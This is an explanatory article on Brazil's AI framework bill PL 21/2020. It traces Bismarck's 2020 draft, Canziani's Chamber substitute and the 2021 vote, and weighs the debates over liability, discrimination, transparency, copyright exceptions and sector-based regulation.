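# Brazil's AI framework bill PL 21/2020

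## From Bismarck's 2020 draft to the Chamber vote of September 2021

PL 21/2020 was a Brazilian bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) to set general rules for artificial intelligence, and the first bill on the subject to pass either house of Congress. Eduardo Bismarck, a deputy from the north-eastern state of Ceará, introduced it in February 2020. The Chamber of Deputies passed it on 29 September 2021 in a version rewritten by another deputy, Luisa Canziani. It never became law. On 10 December 2024 the Senate approved its own bill, PL 2338/2023, which classes AI systems by level of risk (Brasil de Fato, *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, 2024). The Senate set PL 21/2020 aside the same day.

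Brazil's Congress has two houses, the Chamber of Deputies with 513 members and the Federal Senate with 81, and a bill must pass both before it goes to the president. In the Chamber, a bill normally goes first to committees, where one legislator, the rapporteur, reports on it and may propose a substitute, which is a complete new text under the same number. Canziani, as rapporteur, proposed a substitute, so "PL 21/2020" refers to two quite different documents: Bismarck's original of 16 articles (the 2020 draft) and Canziani's version of 10 (the Chamber text). Deputies can also vote to put a bill under the urgency procedure, which lets it go to the floor before the committees finish, but they must still vote on the bill itself later.

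The bill also relied on existing Brazilian law. The general data protection law, Law 13.709 of 2018 (the LGPD, from its Portuguese initials), governs what companies and public bodies may do with personal data. According to *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* (2022), a submission to the Senate by the internet research institute IRIS, article 20 of the LGPD lets people whose interests are affected by an automated decision ask for a review of it, and for clear information about the criteria and procedures behind it, within the limits of trade secrecy.

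Civil liability law determines who pays for damage. Under fault-based liability, which Brazilian lawyers call "subjective", the injured person must prove intent or negligence. Under strict ("objective") liability, the injured person only has to prove the damage and its cause. Suppose a hospital's software misreads a scan and a patient goes untreated. Under strict liability, the patient must show that the software's error caused the harm. Under fault-based liability, the patient must also show that somebody at the hospital or the developer was careless, and proving this may depend on design records that only the developer holds.

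### The 2020 draft

CEST's *Relatório sobre Inteligência Artificial e o Projeto de Lei 21/20* (2022), a report that a research centre at the University of São Paulo and its partners sent to the Senate, reprints Bismarck's text in full. In article 2, Bismarck defined an AI system as a system based on a computational process that can, for a given set of human-defined goals, make predictions and recommendations or take decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The definition does not specify a technique, so a hand-written formula for ranking loan applicants would seem to qualify as easily as a neural network. Since the draft had no risk categories, the same duties would have applied to both.

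Those duties fell on "agents of artificial intelligence", who could be individuals, companies or public bodies. Bismarck sorted them by the phase of a system's life in which they took part. Development agents were those involved in planning and design, collecting and processing data, building the model, verifying and validating it, or deploying it. Operation agents were those involved in monitoring and running the system. Because deployment counted as development, a bank that bought a credit-scoring model and installed it in its branches would have been a development agent for the installation and an operation agent from then on.

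On the other side stood the "interested parties", meaning everyone whom an AI system involves or affects, directly or indirectly. Article 7 gave them three rights:

- to know which institution is responsible for the system;
- to have clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures of a system that affects them adversely, subject to trade and industrial secrets;
- to have clear and complete information about the system's use of their sensitive data, a category that the LGPD defines.

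They could exercise these rights at any time by writing to the responsible institution or to another agent, and under article 8 they could go to court, alone or collectively. All three were rights to information. The draft contained no new right to contest a decision or have a person review it, but stated that article 20 of the LGPD would continue to apply. Its right to information was wider than the LGPD's in one respect. The LGPD protects people whose data a system processes, whereas article 7 would have covered anyone the system harmed, even if it had not processed their data.

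Article 9 required agents to disclose publicly which institution was responsible for establishing the system, supply the information promised in article 7, ensure that the data complied with the LGPD, and protect the system continuously against cyberattack. They could deploy a system only after an adequate assessment of its objectives, its benefits and the risks of each phase. Whoever was responsible for establishing the system had to shut it down if human control was no longer possible.

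It is hard to say how the draft's shutdown duty would have worked. Bismarck did not define "human control" or the party "responsible for establishing" a system, a role that matches neither of his two kinds of agent. If one company trained a model, a second adapted it and a third ran it, the draft gave no way to tell which of them had to switch it off.

Bismarck's draft settled very little about liability. It made agents answer "in the form of the law" for an AI system's decisions, which left the choice between fault-based and strict liability to whatever other statute governed the case. The article's last paragraph places responsibility on development and operation agents according to their functions, but it refers to the cybersecurity duty in item VI instead of the duty to answer for decisions in item V, which looks like a numbering slip. Rommell Sandoval Rosales, a commentator in the CEST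 report, headed part of his commentary "rules on liability are missing".

The draft's other instrument was the AI impact report. Article 2 describes it as documentation, kept by the agents, that covers the system's life cycle and the safeguards and risk-management measures for each phase, including security and privacy. Under article 13, the federal government, the states, the Federal District and the municipalities could recommend standards and good practices and, if they justified the need, ask agents to publish such a report. The draft attached no consequence to a refusal. So although an agent had to assess a system before deploying it, outsiders would see an assessment only if a public body asked for a report and the agent agreed to publish one.

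None of the bill's 16 articles sets a fine or any other penalty, and none creates or names an authority to supervise compliance. FGV (2022), a technical note on the bill from the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and research institution, has a chapter on the missing penalties. The LGPD, by comparison, provides for a regulator and fines. The duties in article 9 might still have had some force, since people could sue and a judge could presumably have treated a skipped assessment as evidence of negligence. Enforcement would then have depended on people with the means to bring a case.

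Much of the rest concerned the state as promoter and user of AI. Public bodies that built or ran AI systems would have followed the same rules as private agents (article 11). The state was to ease the adoption of AI in public services to make them more efficient and cut costs (article 12), and to teach responsible use of AI at every level of education (article 14). Under article 3, anyone interpreting the law would have had to consider AI's importance for innovation, competitiveness and growth, alongside the law's principles. The law would have taken effect thirty days after publication, a short time for duties that applied to every organisation running an AI system.

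### What Bismarck took from the OECD

In his justification for the bill, Bismarck argued that AI was transforming societies, economic sectors and the world of work, and that its spread was inevitable. He pointed to the principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had issued in the first half of 2019 as a non-binding recommendation to governments. Brazil is not an OECD member but had signed up to them.

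Bismarck's draft took its definition of AI, its phases of the life cycle, its principles and several of its instructions to government from a 2019 OECD document. The OECD defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that can, for given human-defined objectives, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Bismarck's definition is close to a translation, but it omits the OECD's remark that systems vary in their autonomy.

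| OECD recommendation, 2019 | 2020 draft |
|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Art. 6, I: use AI for results that benefit people and the planet |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Art. 6, II and III: respect dignity, privacy and labour rights; no discriminatory, unlawful or abusive use |
| Transparency and explainability | Art. 6, IV: openness about how systems work, within trade secrecy; make people aware that they are dealing with one, at work too |
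| Robustness, security and safety | Art. 6, V: manage risks and keep decisions traceable |
| Accountability | Art. 6, VI: agents demonstrate that they follow the rules |
| Governments should invest in research | Art. 10, I: encourage public and private investment |
| Governments should prepare workers for change | Art. 5, IV and art. 10, V: train people as the labour market shifts |
| Governments should co-operate internationally | Art. 5, V: share knowledge and adopt global technical standards |

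The OECD recommendation counts the companies that build and run AI among its "stakeholders", which is harmless in a policy document. Bismarck used the same definition for his "interested parties" but gave them legal rights, so on a literal reading of article 7, a developer could demand information just as a rejected loan applicant could. The OECD also wanted people adversely affected by a system to have information so that they could challenge the outcome, but article 7 left out any provision for a challenge.

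Judging by the wording, the duties in article 9 seem to come from a different source. The Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, published by the civil society coalition The Public Voice in October 2018, use very similar terms to require that institutions deploy a system only after adequately evaluating its purpose, benefits and risks, that the responsible institution be named publicly, and that a system be ended if it has escaped human control. The OECD's 2019 text has no shutdown duty, so the 2020 draft was somewhat more demanding than its main source, at least on paper.

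### Seventeen months in committee, twelve weeks to the floor

Bismarck introduced the bill on 4 February 2020, according to *Introduced Bill 21/2020 to House of Representatives*, a timeline in the Digital Policy Alert database of digital regulation. Eight days later the bill was with the Chamber's committee on science and technology, communication and informatics, where it stayed for almost seventeen months.

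Meanwhile, in April 2021, the federal government set up a national AI strategy, the Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial, led by the science ministry. The *Nota Técnica* (2021) on the bill by Data Privacy Brasil, a data protection research organisation, describes the strategy and its thematic axes. Brazil still had no AI statute, and the strategy, as a policy document, gave citizens no rights and imposed no duties on companies.

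The bill began to advance on 6 July 2021, when the request for urgency came before the full Chamber. *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 06/07/2021* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2021), the Chamber's summary of the sitting, lists speakers from four parties giving their benches guidance on the request: the Workers' Party (PT), the Liberal Party (PL), Bismarck's own Democratic Labour Party (PDT) and the left-wing Socialism and Liberty Party (PSOL). PSOL's Talíria Petrone used the occasion to ask the Chamber's leadership to publish the agenda with proper notice. That day, deputies also took up urgency requests for bills on sports law, vaccine priority for pregnant women and a prize for women in science.

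The summary doesn't record the result or which way each party advised its deputies to vote, but the request clearly passed. Canziani, by then the committee's rapporteur, said so at a committee hearing, in remarks that the software industry association ABES republished from the Chamber's news agency. Canziani explained that the request was partly meant to take the discussion to the floor and give the subject prominence, and that the text would still go through "a lot of dialogue, construction, listening and a lot of reflection". Digital Policy Alert's timeline wrongly gives 6 July as the date the Chamber approved the bill. Deputies approved a faster procedure that day and voted on the bill twelve weeks later.

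The committee held a public hearing on 8 July, two days after the urgency vote. Paulo Curado, who spoke there, was innovation director of the private technology centre CPQD and head of an AI innovation network backed by the science ministry. His slides, *Inteligência Artificial*, present the centre's work on speech recognition, fraud detection and automated decisions. Bruno Bioni of Data Privacy Brasil, which wanted structural changes to the bill, also took part in the committee's hearings.

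People outside Congress were still discussing Bismarck's text on 25 September, when CEST and its partners held an international online meeting on the bill. More than 600 people watched. One panellist, the diplomat Eugenio Garcia, said the bill's principles were too open for it to count as regulation proper and described it as a governance framework, but he liked its balance between rights and obligations.

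The bill soon lost that balance. ABES (2021), in a manifesto urging deputies to pass the bill, dates Canziani's substitute to 28 September, three days after the meeting and one day before the floor vote. The change also appears in the Chamber's one-line descriptions of the bill. In July its clerks described the bill as establishing "principles, rights and duties" for the use of AI, but by the end of September the description had become "foundations, principles and guidelines" for the development and application of AI.

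### The vote of 29 September 2021

Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 29/09/2021* (2021), the official summary of the sitting, gives the order of events but, like the July summary, no vote counts. Deputies considered a motion to remove the bill from the agenda, and speakers for Podemos, Novo, Cidadania, the PL, the Green Party and the PT gave their parties' guidance on it. The motion must have failed, because Canziani then delivered the report on the bill from the floor. Under urgency, the rapporteur can report to the whole house before the committee has finished its work.

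Leo de Brito of the PT next spoke for a motion to postpone the debate by one session, saying that the text needed adjustments. That motion also failed, and the debate opened. Partway through, de Brito announced that the PT was withdrawing its obstruction motions. According to *Câmara aprova auxílio social para gás de cozinha*, a report by Congresso em Foco, a news site that covers Congress, he cancelled the request for postponement and committed the party to vote in favour. But the official order of speeches shows that seven parties had already given guidance on the postponement by then, so he probably gave up a further round of delaying motions instead. The withdrawal ended the PT's resistance to a vote that day, and Bismarck thanked de Brito for it from the floor.

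Canziani told the house that the text took risk-based management from the European Union and its concepts of AI from the OECD, and that failing to pass it that day would hold back investment. Deputies then approved the replacement text by 413 votes to 15, according to the law firm TozziniFreire in *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian "Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2021). Congresso em Foco named PSOL as the only party to vote against. Petrone had argued that there was too little discussion and too few public hearings. PSOL had won ten seats at the 2018 election, so a few of the 15 votes presumably came from other parties.

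The PT had stopped trying to delay the bill but kept its amendments, and the Chamber voted on two of them after the main text. One would have required a prior impact study for high-risk AI projects, with a public report. The other called for ways for users to participate effectively in preventing discrimination by AI programs. Deputies rejected both. The first would have gone further than the 2020 draft, which only allowed public bodies to request reports on individual systems and required them to justify each request.

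The Chamber moved directly on to a cooking gas subsidy, and Congresso em Foco's headline was about the subsidy. The AI bill reached the Senate on 3 February 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert. Senators had already introduced two AI bills there, PL 5051/2019 and PL 872/2021.

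## The case for a law of principles: what the Chamber passed and why its backers wanted it

The Chamber text consists mostly of instructions for future AI regulators. It defines AI, lists objectives and principles, and sets conditions that public bodies must meet before writing any specific rule. Canziani defended this design by arguing that the technology keeps changing. According to The Rio Times, she said the aim was "to build a principled law" that promotes the use of technology and keeps people at the centre of the debate.

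Fifteen business associations made the fuller case in ABES's *Manifesto Multissetorial em Defesa do Marco Legal para a Inteligência Artificial*, which they sent to Congress on the day of the vote, according to ABES (2021). Software and IT companies signed through ABES, Brasscom, the Assespro federation and ACATE, AI businesses through ABRIA and I2AI, and internet and e-commerce companies through ALAI and Câmara-e.net. Most of the others represent businesses likely to use AI on customers or workers: credit bureaus (ANBC), ride-hailing and delivery platforms (Amobitec and ABO2O), financial technology companies (Zetta), shopkeepers (CNDL) and São Paulo's commerce federation (FecomercioSP). Movimento Brasil Competitivo, which campaigns for economic competitiveness, also signed, but no consumer, patient or labour organisation did.

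The signatories clearly stood to benefit from the rewrite. Under the 2020 draft, a credit bureau would have had to assess its scoring model before using it and disclose its criteria to people the score harmed. Canziani's version dropped the assessment and narrowed the disclosure. Despite this interest, some of the associations' arguments are fairly sound.

### Would detailed rules have aged badly?

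The associations argued that there was no consensus abroad on regulating AI, so the statute should stay general and leave the details to later regulations or laws. They had some academic support from Fábio Cozman, who directed the University of São Paulo's AI centre. According to ABES, he told the July hearing that the European Union expected to discuss its own proposal for two or three years and that even the basic terms were hard to define.

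Article 2 of the text that the Câmara dos Deputados sent to the Senate defines an AI system as one that works from human-defined goals, can learn to perceive, interpret and interact with its surroundings, and makes predictions, recommendations, classifications or decisions. It then gives an open list of techniques, covering machine learning, systems based on knowledge or logic, and statistical and optimisation methods. Canziani attributed the concepts to the OECD, but the list nearly repeats an annex to the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act.

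The article then excludes automation that runs only on pre-programmed parameters and cannot learn from its surroundings. This would have exempted payroll software and the hand-written loan formula that the 2020 draft seemed to cover. But the exclusion fits poorly with the article's list of techniques, which includes knowledge-based systems. An expert system in which programmers enter doctors' rules for diagnosing a disease is one such system, but it may not learn anything, so its owner could have argued that the law did not apply.

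OpenAI released ChatGPT fourteen months after the vote, and article 2 did not list generated content among the outputs of AI, although the European Commission's proposal did. A court would probably have applied the law to chatbots anyway, since the Chamber's text mentions them elsewhere. The EU's experience supports the backers' case better. Its legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before they adopted the AI Act in 2024, because the Commission had built its proposal around specific uses.

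Article 6 of the Chamber of Deputies' *Bill of Law No. 21, of 2020* (2020) would have let public bodies write specific rules for AI "only when absolutely necessary to guarantee compliance with the provisions of current legislation" (English translation). Read literally, a new rule could only help to enforce an existing law. If AI caused a harm that no statute covered, regulators would have had to wait for Congress to act. That restriction seems strange in a bill justified mainly on the grounds that nobody could predict the technology.

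A regulator that met this condition had to base its rule on evidence, hold a public consultation, preferably online, and carry out a regulatory impact analysis, which sets out the problem, compares the options (including doing nothing) and estimates their effects. A 2020 decree already required federal agencies to carry out such analyses. Business groups later went further in the *Carta Aberta Regulação de IA*, an open letter that ABES also signed, calling for an analysis across sectors before any vote on general, prescriptive AI legislation.

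These steps would have guarded against hasty rules. But although the Chamber text required regulators to do an impact analysis before restricting an AI system, it did not require companies to do one before launching a system.

### Training on copyrighted works

Article 5 includes one quite specific rule among its principles, called "data availability". Training an AI system on protected data, databases and texts would not infringe copyright, as long as this did not affect the owner's normal exploitation of the work. The 2020 draft had nothing on the subject, and the associations did not mention it in their manifesto.

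The clause mattered because Brazil's copyright law generally requires permission to copy a work, and training a model normally involves copying. The clause's limit resembles part of a test in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Canziani's version left out two other conditions in the treaty, which confines exceptions to special cases and forbids unreasonable harm to the author's legitimate interests. It also didn't require payment to authors, let them opt out or limit the exception to research.

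Suppose a developer trained a language model on a newspaper's archive. If the newspaper relied on subscriptions and the model did not reproduce its articles, the developer could say that normal exploitation continued. If the newspaper also sold training licences, it would lose sales to unpaid copying. Few publishers sold such licences in 2021. The exception would presumably have narrowed as a licensing market grew, but while it applied developers had little reason to buy licences, so the market might not have grown much.

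The clause refers only to the author's right (*direito de autor*), but Brazilian law gives performers and record producers separate "related" rights. On a narrow reading, a developer who trained a model on recordings would have had a defence against the songwriter but not against the record label.

The creative industries objected later, during the debate over the Senate's bill. According to *Mercado fonográfico defende a criatividade humana* (2024), an article from the record companies' association Pro-Música Brasil, representatives of music, drama, audiovisual production and publishing were mainly worried about generative AI, because its developers use huge collections of existing work. A group of creative-sector bodies sent senators a letter proposing provisions for the bill.

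### Who would regulate

The associations pointed out that AI would spread through nearly every industry, from oil prospecting to livestock farming, often without using personal data. They wanted each sector's regulators to judge its risks, with no prohibitions set in advance. Article 8 assigned this to those regulators, under regulations from the federal executive. The regulators would monitor how AI users managed risk, establish "rights, duties, and responsibilities" and recognise self-regulatory institutions.

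The backers' best argument is probably that a central regulator would overlap with agencies that already set standards of conduct and decide how much operational risk companies can take. Eighteen business bodies, including associations of hospitals, health insurers, private universities and pension funds, developed this argument in ABES's *Contribuições do setor empresarial aos trabalhos da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), a submission to the experts whom the Senate had asked to draft a replacement bill. They said legislators should give general guidance on high risk and leave regulators to apply it in context.

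Suppose a hospital buys software to find tumours in chest scans. Anvisa, the federal health regulator, already oversees medical devices, including software. Under the Chamber text, if Anvisa found that the software posed a high risk, it could have asked for information about the safety measures, within the limits of trade secrecy. Before making a new rule, such as one requiring a trial on Brazilian patients, it would have had to weigh the software's risk against its social and economic benefits and against the risks of similar systems without AI.

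The comparison with existing practice makes sense up to a point. If the software misses 8 of every 100 tumours and radiologists working alone miss 12, banning it would lead to more deaths. But the comparison weakens the case for a milder rule, such as requiring a cheap extra check, even if that check would cut the misses to 4. It is also unclear whether a radiologist counts as a "similar system".

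The hospital might instead have relied on a code of conduct. Article 4 encouraged industries to write their own codes, which could serve as "indicative elements of compliance". A judge could have treated the hospital's adherence to a code as evidence in its favour without being bound by that evidence. The codes had to respect the bill's principles, but the bill did not require independent audits or patient involvement in drafting the codes.

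Article 7 also encouraged regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator temporarily relaxes some rules so that a company can test a product under supervision. The article did not specify which rules a regulator could relax.

The scheme works less well for a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, because recruitment has no equivalent of Anvisa. Data Privacy Brasil's *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338* (2025), a legal opinion on the Senate's bill, describes a coordinating authority with full regulatory powers where no sector regulator exists. Canziani's Chamber text named no such authority, so the federal executive would have had to find a suitable body. That body would then have faced conflicting instructions, because article 8 required it to establish rights and duties while article 6 allowed specific rules only when absolutely necessary.

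States and cities could not have filled the gap either, because the bill's wording placed AI under federal control. Article 9 describes AI systems as "technological representations" from informatics and computer science, and Article 22 of the Constitution gives the federal government the power to legislate on informatics. At CEST and its partners' September 2021 meeting, the lawyer Silvia Melchior mentioned AI bills in Ceará, Paraíba and Minas Gerais. In an open letter with other technology groups and two parliamentary caucuses, ABES argued that differing local laws would distort competition and burden new entrants most, such as small and medium-sized companies.

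Differing state rules are a real cost for a start-up selling across 26 states and the Federal District. But avoiding that cost meant that a state assembly wanting to limit its police force's use of face recognition would probably have had to wait for Congress. The assembly might have argued in court that its law concerned policing and not informatics, since an ordinary statute cannot change the Constitution's division of powers.

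### What Canziani removed, and whether existing law could replace it

The 2020 draft contained rights and duties as well as basic principles, though their enforcement was weak. TozziniFreire understated the difference between the two versions of the bill when it described both as proposing only basic principles.

| 2020 draft | Chamber text |
|---|---|
| List of affected people's rights (art. 7) | No list; a transparency principle, plus any rights that sector bodies established |
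| Provision for individual and collective lawsuits (art. 8) | None; general law on lawsuits still applies |
| Assessment before deployment (art. 9) | None; a principle of managing risk by reasonable means, subject to economic feasibility |
| Shutdown if human control is no longer possible (art. 9) | None |
| Impact report, which public bodies could ask agents to publish (arts. 2 and 13) | None; agents document their internal management, and public bodies may request safety information in high-risk cases |
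| Respect for labour rights (arts. 4 and 6) | None |
| Preference for open technologies and standards (art. 10) | None |

Bismarck congratulated Canziani on the floor and asked deputies to approve the new text with the cuts, according to the official summary from the Câmara dos Deputados.

The rewrite would have made a practical difference to a patient whose tumour the hospital's software missed. Under the 2020 draft, she could have asked the hospital or the developer what criteria the software used and what it did with her health data.

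Under the Chamber text, she could have invoked the transparency principle to learn who operated the system and, if the system posed a relevant risk to fundamental rights, the general criteria behind it. Only a public body could have asked about safety measures. To get the developer's test results, the hospital would have had to rely on its contract.

The associations argued that other laws already offered protection. They wrote that Brazil had a "robust" institutional and regulatory system, so it needed neither a new authority nor specific sanctions for AI, and that using existing bodies suited a country short of public money. Article 4 accordingly called for alignment with the LGPD, the consumer code and the laws on competition, internet use and access to public information.

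The argument is reasonably strong in the patient's case. Anvisa has its own powers to inspect and punish, the LGPD covers her health data, and she can sue. However, the LGPD's right to a review applies only to decisions made solely by automated means, so it might not have helped her if a radiologist had signed the report.

The Chamber text created no regulator and no sanctions of its own, so a company that ignored its principles faced a penalty only if it also broke another law. A rejected job applicant would have had no sector regulator to complain to and might not have known that software had ranked the applications. Paulo Rená's slides for IRIS, *Inteligência artificial e regulação*, listed the lack of enforcement methods and impact analysis among the bill's faults.

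This argument is also in some tension with the case for passing a bill at all. Rafael Sebben of Fenainfo, a federation of IT companies, told the July hearing that his organisation opposed any regulation, partly because the LGPD and the consumer code already covered several of the proposals. Canziani and the fifteen associations wanted a statute anyway, mainly to encourage investment. The Senado Federal later recorded the same reasoning, that uncertainty might continue to deter investors without a legal framework.

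BNamericas' *Why Brazil's AI regulations are good news for utilities* (2021) argued that a consolidated framework would lower electricity companies' risk of regulatory penalties and so encourage them to invest. These companies were using AI to analyse data from smart meters. The bill would have made new rules harder to write and local laws easier to challenge, which investors might well have welcomed. But it left existing penalties in place, and companies would still have had to guess how courts would read terms such as "absolutely necessary" and "normal exploitation".

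By June 2022, the eighteen business bodies were willing to accept more regulation than the Chamber had passed. They still called a new agency premature and wanted self-regulation by default, but they proposed minimum governance standards, with mandatory procedures for high-risk systems and voluntary ones for the rest. They also accepted that the state could inspect companies and punish breaches.

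## The case against the bill: liability, discrimination, transparency and haste

Canziani's rewrite also settled who pays when an AI system causes harm, which Bismarck had left to other statutes. Under article 6, item VI, of the text that the Câmara dos Deputados sent to the Senate, rules on the liability of AI developers and operators had to follow the fault-based model "unless the law provides otherwise". The rules also had to take into account how far each developer or operator took part in the harm, and how they could show compliance through "reasonable efforts" in line with international standards and best market practice.

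Lawyers and digital rights groups objected strongly. *Promoting irresponsible AI*, a commentary by Brazilian critics that the German political foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung published after the Chamber vote, argued that a victim would have to find the specific agent who made a mistake during the system's life cycle, then prove intent or negligence. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022), a network of 51 academic and civil society organisations, told the Senate's commission of jurists that a fault rule could not deal properly with harm from AI. Both were commenting on the Chamber text.

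The critics raised two problems, which they often conflated. The first is that the developer holds the records that would prove carelessness. Fernandes (2022), in *Nem subjetiva, nem objetiva*, pointed out that under a fault rule the developer could stay silent in court and let the victim's claim fail. The second problem is that a model learns its behaviour from data, so it can make a damaging error even though everyone involved took reasonable care. The victim would then get nothing, even with full access to the records. A judge can solve the first problem by making the developer prove that it was careful, but only some form of strict liability solves the second.

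The critics also disagreed on what liability rule should replace the bill's. *Brazilian Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, by Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues, is the English version of IRIS's submission to the Senate. It proposed strict liability for companies and institutions, which could then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Individual programmers and researchers would pay only if they were personally at fault. Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto preferred rules that varied with the type of AI.

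Fernandes proposed a regime between fault and strict liability, similar to the rule for animals. If a dog bites a passer-by, its owner must pay unless they can prove one of a few defences, such as that the victim was to blame. Fernandes reserved "strict" for regimes that allow almost no defence, such as the one for nuclear accidents. Most Brazilian lawyers use the term more loosely, so his middle regime is close to what the other critics wanted.

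The best reply to all these objections is that item VI changed little. It instructed public bodies on future rules, and it applied only where no statute provided otherwise. Brazil's Civil Code already makes fault the general rule and imposes strict liability where an activity by its nature puts other people's rights at risk. But a judge deciding whether automated hiring or credit scoring was a risky activity might well have read item VI as a sign that Congress thought it was not. According to Fernandes, the jurists Caitlin Mulholland, Anderson Schreiber and Nelson Rosenvald rejected the fault-based default at the Senate's hearings in May 2022. Fernandes also reports that many speakers there argued that existing law already provided the necessary tools, so a generic rule for AI would be useless or even dangerous.

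### Three people who might have sued

The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung commentators argued that item VI would place an "enormous burden" on victims, such as a man whom police arrest because a camera system wrongly matches his face to a wanted person's. They cited arrests in Rio de Janeiro and other states. Their objection is weakest in this case, because article 6, § 4 makes public bodies liable for damage their officials cause and lets them recover the money from an official who acted with intent or negligence. That provision nearly copies a rule in the Constitution, which an ordinary statute could not have removed.

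The man would have had to show the harm and its cause, but not that an officer was careless. He might still have lost if the court found the arrest lawful given the information the police had, but the bill did not create that obstacle. If he had instead sued the company that sold the software, Item VI would have required him to prove that the company was at fault.

In the second case, a bank refuses a woman a loan because a credit bureau's model has confused her record with a defaulter's. Article 6, § 3, made agents liable to consumers regardless of fault, so she would not have had to prove fault. She would still have had to show that the refusal was wrongful and harmed her, since a bank may lawfully turn down a loan. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wrote that the fault regime would put the burden of proof on the consumer, but it also accepted that consumer law would govern such cases.

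Under § 3, though, each agent would have been liable only "within the limit of its effective participation" in the harm. Under the Consumer Code, those who jointly cause damage are each liable for all of it. Suppose a court awarded her R$10,000 and attributed 20% of the harm to the bank, 50% to the bureau and 30% to the firm that built the model. Under the Code, she could collect the full R$10,000 from the bank. On a literal reading of § 3, she could collect only R$2,000 from the bank and would have to pursue the bureau and the software firm, which she had probably never heard of, for the rest.

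A judge might have avoided this result, because § 3 also required compliance with the Consumer Code, and Brazil's 2011 law on credit histories makes the database, its source and the lender jointly liable. Still, the limit seems worse for consumers than the fault rule that most critics attacked. Silva and colleagues came closest to raising this problem when they asked for clear limits on joint and subsidiary liability.

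The objection is strongest for a job applicant. Suppose a private company used software that ranked a Black candidate low because it had learned from past hires, who were nearly all white. She would not be a consumer and the company would not be a public body, so neither exception would have helped her. She would have had to prove damage, cause and fault. The employer could have said that it bought a reputable product, and the developer could have pointed to its "reasonable efforts". If few developers tested for racial bias, a developer that had not done so might have argued that skipping the test was normal, although item VI referred to best practice, not common practice.

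Existing law would have given her some help. The LGPD allows a judge to reverse the burden of proof when the person whose data a company processed would find it too hard to prove the case. That deals with the evidence problem, but it might not have helped her if the developer had taken reasonable care and the software had still ranked her unfairly.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede also worried that companies could argue nobody was at fault for a cartel if their pricing algorithms had learned to keep prices high without anyone ordering it. The worry about algorithms is reasonable, but Brazil's competition law already punishes such conduct regardless of fault, and item VI would not have changed that law.

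### From "impossibility" to "mitigation"

Article 6 of the 2020 draft, as reprinted in Data Privacy Brasil's comments on that version, listed as a principle the "impossibility" of using AI systems for discriminatory, unlawful or abusive purposes. Bismarck seems to have adapted this from the LGPD, which bars processing personal data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes. Article 5, item III, of the Chamber text replaced "impossibility" with "mitigation of the possibility" of such use. Item IV added a recommendation that developers and operators try to identify and reduce biases contrary to existing law.

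The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung commentators objected that neither item required anyone to achieve a non-discriminatory result, and that together they narrowed the LGPD's ban. Silva and colleagues, also writing about the Chamber text, called the gap dangerous and thought it conflicted with the Constitution and with the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which Brazil had just brought into force. They cited a news report that police in Ceará had included a photo of the American actor Michael B. Jordan among those of suspects in a massacre.

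The rewrite's use of "mitigation" is reasonable in item IV, which concerns unintended bias, because no developer can guarantee a system free of bias. But item III concerns the purposes for which people use a system. A company can choose not to use software to screen out Black applicants, so it makes little sense to ask it only to reduce the possibility.

Bismarck's 2020 draft had the opposite weakness. Its ban on discriminatory purposes, however firmly worded, would not clearly have covered the applicant in the hiring example, because a pattern in old data harmed her and the employer may have had no discriminatory purpose.

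The claim that the bill would have narrowed the LGPD also goes too far. The Chamber text called for harmony with that law and did not repeal any of it, so a bank or employer handling personal data would have remained under the ban. However, the LGPD largely exempts data processing that serves only public security, where the critics saw the worst discrimination. According to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung commentary, 90% of the people arrested in 2019 with the help of face recognition, and whose skin colour was recorded, had darker skin. Without the same percentage for ordinary arrests, it's hard to tell how much of the disparity came from the software and how much from policing in general.

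Coalizão Direitos na Rede wanted the law to make anti-racism a condition for AI development or use to be valid. It admitted that an abstract rule does little for a programmer's daily work, so it also asked for impact reports that could reveal harm to Black people and other groups in advance.

### What people would have had a right to know

Article 5, item V, of the Chamber text gave people a right to clear information about whether they were communicating directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot, and about which company or person operated a system. The right also covered the general criteria that guide a system "when there is potential for relevant risk to fundamental rights".

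The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung commentators wrote that the bill required transparency only when there was a high risk to fundamental rights. In the Portuguese text, that condition applies only to the third situation on the list, and the risk must be "relevant", not "high". The bank in the loan example would therefore have had to identify itself as the operator whatever the risk. Silva and colleagues read the condition correctly and objected, more convincingly, that the list was too short and offered less than the LGPD.

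| | LGPD, art. 20 | 2020 draft, art. 7 | Chamber text, art. 5, V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could ask | People whose data the system processes | Anyone involved or affected | People in general |
| When | A solely automated decision affects their interests | The system affects them adversely | There is potential for relevant risk to fundamental rights |
| What they could learn | Criteria and procedures behind the decision | Criteria and procedures of the system | General criteria that guide the system |

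All three texts protect trade secrets. Under the Chamber text, the applicant would have learned the least about why the software ranked her low, because "general criteria" might mean only a statement that the software considers education and experience. She would also have had to argue that the risk was relevant before she knew the criteria.

But the Chamber text would have helped her in one way, because it wasn't limited to fully automated decisions, as article 20 of the LGPD is. A recruiter's approval of the ranking, like the radiologist's signature on a report, could have taken the decision outside article 20. Silva and colleagues cited a paper by Transparência Brasil, IRIS and other organisations, which found that government bodies often use automated tools to support decisions, but that these decisions generally can't be called fully automated. On a literal reading of article 20, people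 could almost never claim its right to a review.

The bill probably would not have removed anyone's right under the LGPD. Under Brazil's general statute on how laws apply, a new law that adds provisions alongside existing ones does not revoke them. A company might have argued that the AI statute should prevail as the more specific law, but the bill's clause on harmony with the LGPD would have made that argument difficult.

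*Brazil's Draft Laws on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an assessment by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) in Washington, covered the Chamber text and two Senate bills. ICNL feared that with so few transparency requirements, it would be hard to tell when an AI system was breaking the law.

### Duties, penalties and the European proposal

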